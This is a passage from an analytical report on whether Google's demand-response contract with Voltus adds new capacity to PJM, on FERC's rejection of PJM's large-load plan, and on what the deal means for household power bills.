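| Share of customers' cuts that moved | Capacity that is really new | Change in PJM's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,070 MW | 64 MW smaller |
| 25% | 803 MW | 203 MW larger |
| 50% | 535 MW | 471 MW larger |
| All | 0 | 1,006 MW larger |

The break-even point is only about 6%. If more than that moved from elsewhere, adding a matching data center load would leave PJM with a larger shortfall than before.

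Some switching may still lead to new capacity. A rival that has sold the factory's power reduction in an auction owes that reduction to PJM, so it might recruit another customer to provide it. It could instead buy existing capacity from someone else, which would add none.

#### How to check

PJM's registration records are the best place to look, because an aggregator has to register the sites behind its commitments. PJM or its market monitor could check which of the sites Voltus registers for Google were also registered in the previous few years, and with whom. They could then publish the share of megawatts that had moved, without naming any customer. The companies could also hire an auditor to do this. Neither has announced such a check.

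Outsiders can roughly judge whether the Google capacity is new by watching PJM's total demand response. Suppliers offered 7,714 MW in the July auction. If the Google capacity is new and nothing else changes, the total, including capacity that goes directly to utilities, should rise to about 8,800 or 8,900 MW. If the total stays near 7,700 MW while Voltus grows, most of the customers probably came from competitors. But demand response can also shrink because factories close or PJM tightens its rules, which would hide an addition.

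Demand response has room to grow. Suppliers offered 10,912 MW of it for 2021/22, about 3,200 MW more than in July. Some of the customers who have left since then could return, and they would count as new because PJM no longer relies on them. Google's long contract might bring them back, although high auction prices haven't.

New capacity is easiest to identify when it comes from batteries. If a warehouse buys a battery because the contract guarantees income through 2040, that capacity is clearly new. A factory that has taken part in demand response since 2015 is weak evidence of new capacity, regardless of who its current agreement is with.

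### PJM's plan to cut off data centers first

PJM's board proposed a rule that would have required new large loads either to bring their own capacity or to accept cuts when PJM asked for them. According to RTO Insider, the plan also included a faster connection process for new power plants and a better load forecast. The market monitor wanted to go further by making large loads wait in its proposed queue. FERC denied a complaint that the monitor brought on the subject in November 2025.

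Under PJM's version, a data center could have connected without new supply if it agreed to lose power before other customers in a shortage. This would have protected households if the promised capacity failed to appear, which the Voltus contract doesn't do.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October 2026, including the interim service for data centers without matching supply and the "bring your own new capacity" rules. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC did so because the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports that FERC kept two small pieces.

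The first reason follows from how American law divides authority over electricity. FERC regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission, while states regulate the utilities that sell power to final customers. A data center usually buys from such a utility, so a rule about when it loses service extends into matters that states regulate. As for discrimination, the plan could have treated two data centers of the same size very differently, cutting power to one first because it connected later or had no new power plant to supply it. PJM could reasonably defend that difference because the newer data center adds to a shortage, but it evidently hadn't persuaded FERC.

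#### Since the rejection

The decision leaves the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). It was also PJM's second setback in two weeks. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM had planned to accept offers in its one-time backstop purchase from 30 September. FERC approved only part of that plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed it.

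In a wider federal proceeding that remains open, FERC has ordered grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. PJM responded in November with a plan to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other grid operators' filings included rules for customers who bring their own capacity. The law firm White & Case notes that interested parties get 30 days to comment on the responses, so FERC is unlikely to decide before mid-December 2026.

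A joint review could help PJM avoid connecting load faster than supply, but it would not by itself make a data center pay for the supply or accept power cuts first.

#### A deal that no rule requires

Google's contract with Voltus is voluntary, and FERC's decision means that PJM can't currently require anything similar from Google's competitors. The forecast for 2028/29 includes 16,436 MW of data center growth, which needs about 15,450 MW of accredited capacity. Even if all the capacity from Voltus is new, it would cover about 7% of that need, so a household's bill depends far more on what the other companies do.

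The contract also gives non-participants no rights. If Voltus delivered half of what it promised, Google might have a claim against Voltus, but Google's data centers would stay connected and draw on the same reserves as everyone else. PJM's rule would also have required someone to define "new" capacity and check it, whereas Google and Voltus can choose their own definition in a private contract.

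States could fill part of the gap. A state commission could refuse to approve a data center's service agreement unless the data center brings verified new capacity, and could require it to reduce its load when that capacity falls short. A utility could then write the Voltus megawatts into the agreement, so that someone other than Google could enforce Google's promise. But data centers in one state can raise capacity prices in others, so a strict rule in Maryland would do little for Maryland households if the data centers went to Ohio instead.

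On 4 March 2026, Google joined Meta, Microsoft and other data center companies at the White House in a broader pledge to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this pledge under PJM's current rules. PJM buys capacity for everyone in one auction, so a company that pays its own bill in full can still raise the price for other customers.

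Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own generation. He wants PJM to hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor has argued that errors in forecasting new data centers' demand would have little or no effect on other customers if those data centers brought their own new generation. Existing data centers would still affect prices.

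Bowring's word "impossible" seems slightly too strong for a company that actually adds as much capacity as load, since the capacity price stays about the same in the table's equal case. Google could come close to keeping the capacity part of its pledge for 1,070 MW of data centers this way. It would have to show that the customers are new and that they cut their power use as promised, and it would still have to address energy and transmission costs.

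### The Brattle Group's $100 billion

The largest savings figure associated with the deal is the Brattle Group's estimate that US consumers could save more than $100 billion over a decade by making better use of the existing grid. Voltus doesn't say in its June release who commissioned the analysis or how Brattle reached the number. The sponsor matters because companies that sell virtual power plants, or want to connect data centers quickly, benefit from a large estimate.

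The figure is a potential saving for the whole country. If customers shift demand away from the peak, utilities can sell more electricity without building as much, and each customer pays a smaller share of the fixed costs. This reasoning is sound and applies to the Voltus deal to some extent.

At the latest auction price, the deal's 1,070 MW of accredited capacity is worth about $127 million a year, or $1.3 billion over ten years, which is a little over 1% of Brattle's figure. Non-participants don't save this money if Google uses the capacity to cover its own new load, because the value then goes to Google, Voltus and the people they pay.

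People who do not take part could gain if Google's data centers helped pay for existing power lines. PJM's transmission costs were about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly $16 billion a year. If customers shared them according to peak demand, 1,070 MW of data centers would pay about 0.6%, or $100 million a year. A home using 10,500 kWh a year pays around $209 towards transmission at 2026 rates, so its annual bill would fall by about $1.30. This assumes that PJM needs no new lines for the data centers, and an expensive upgrade could easily cancel the saving.
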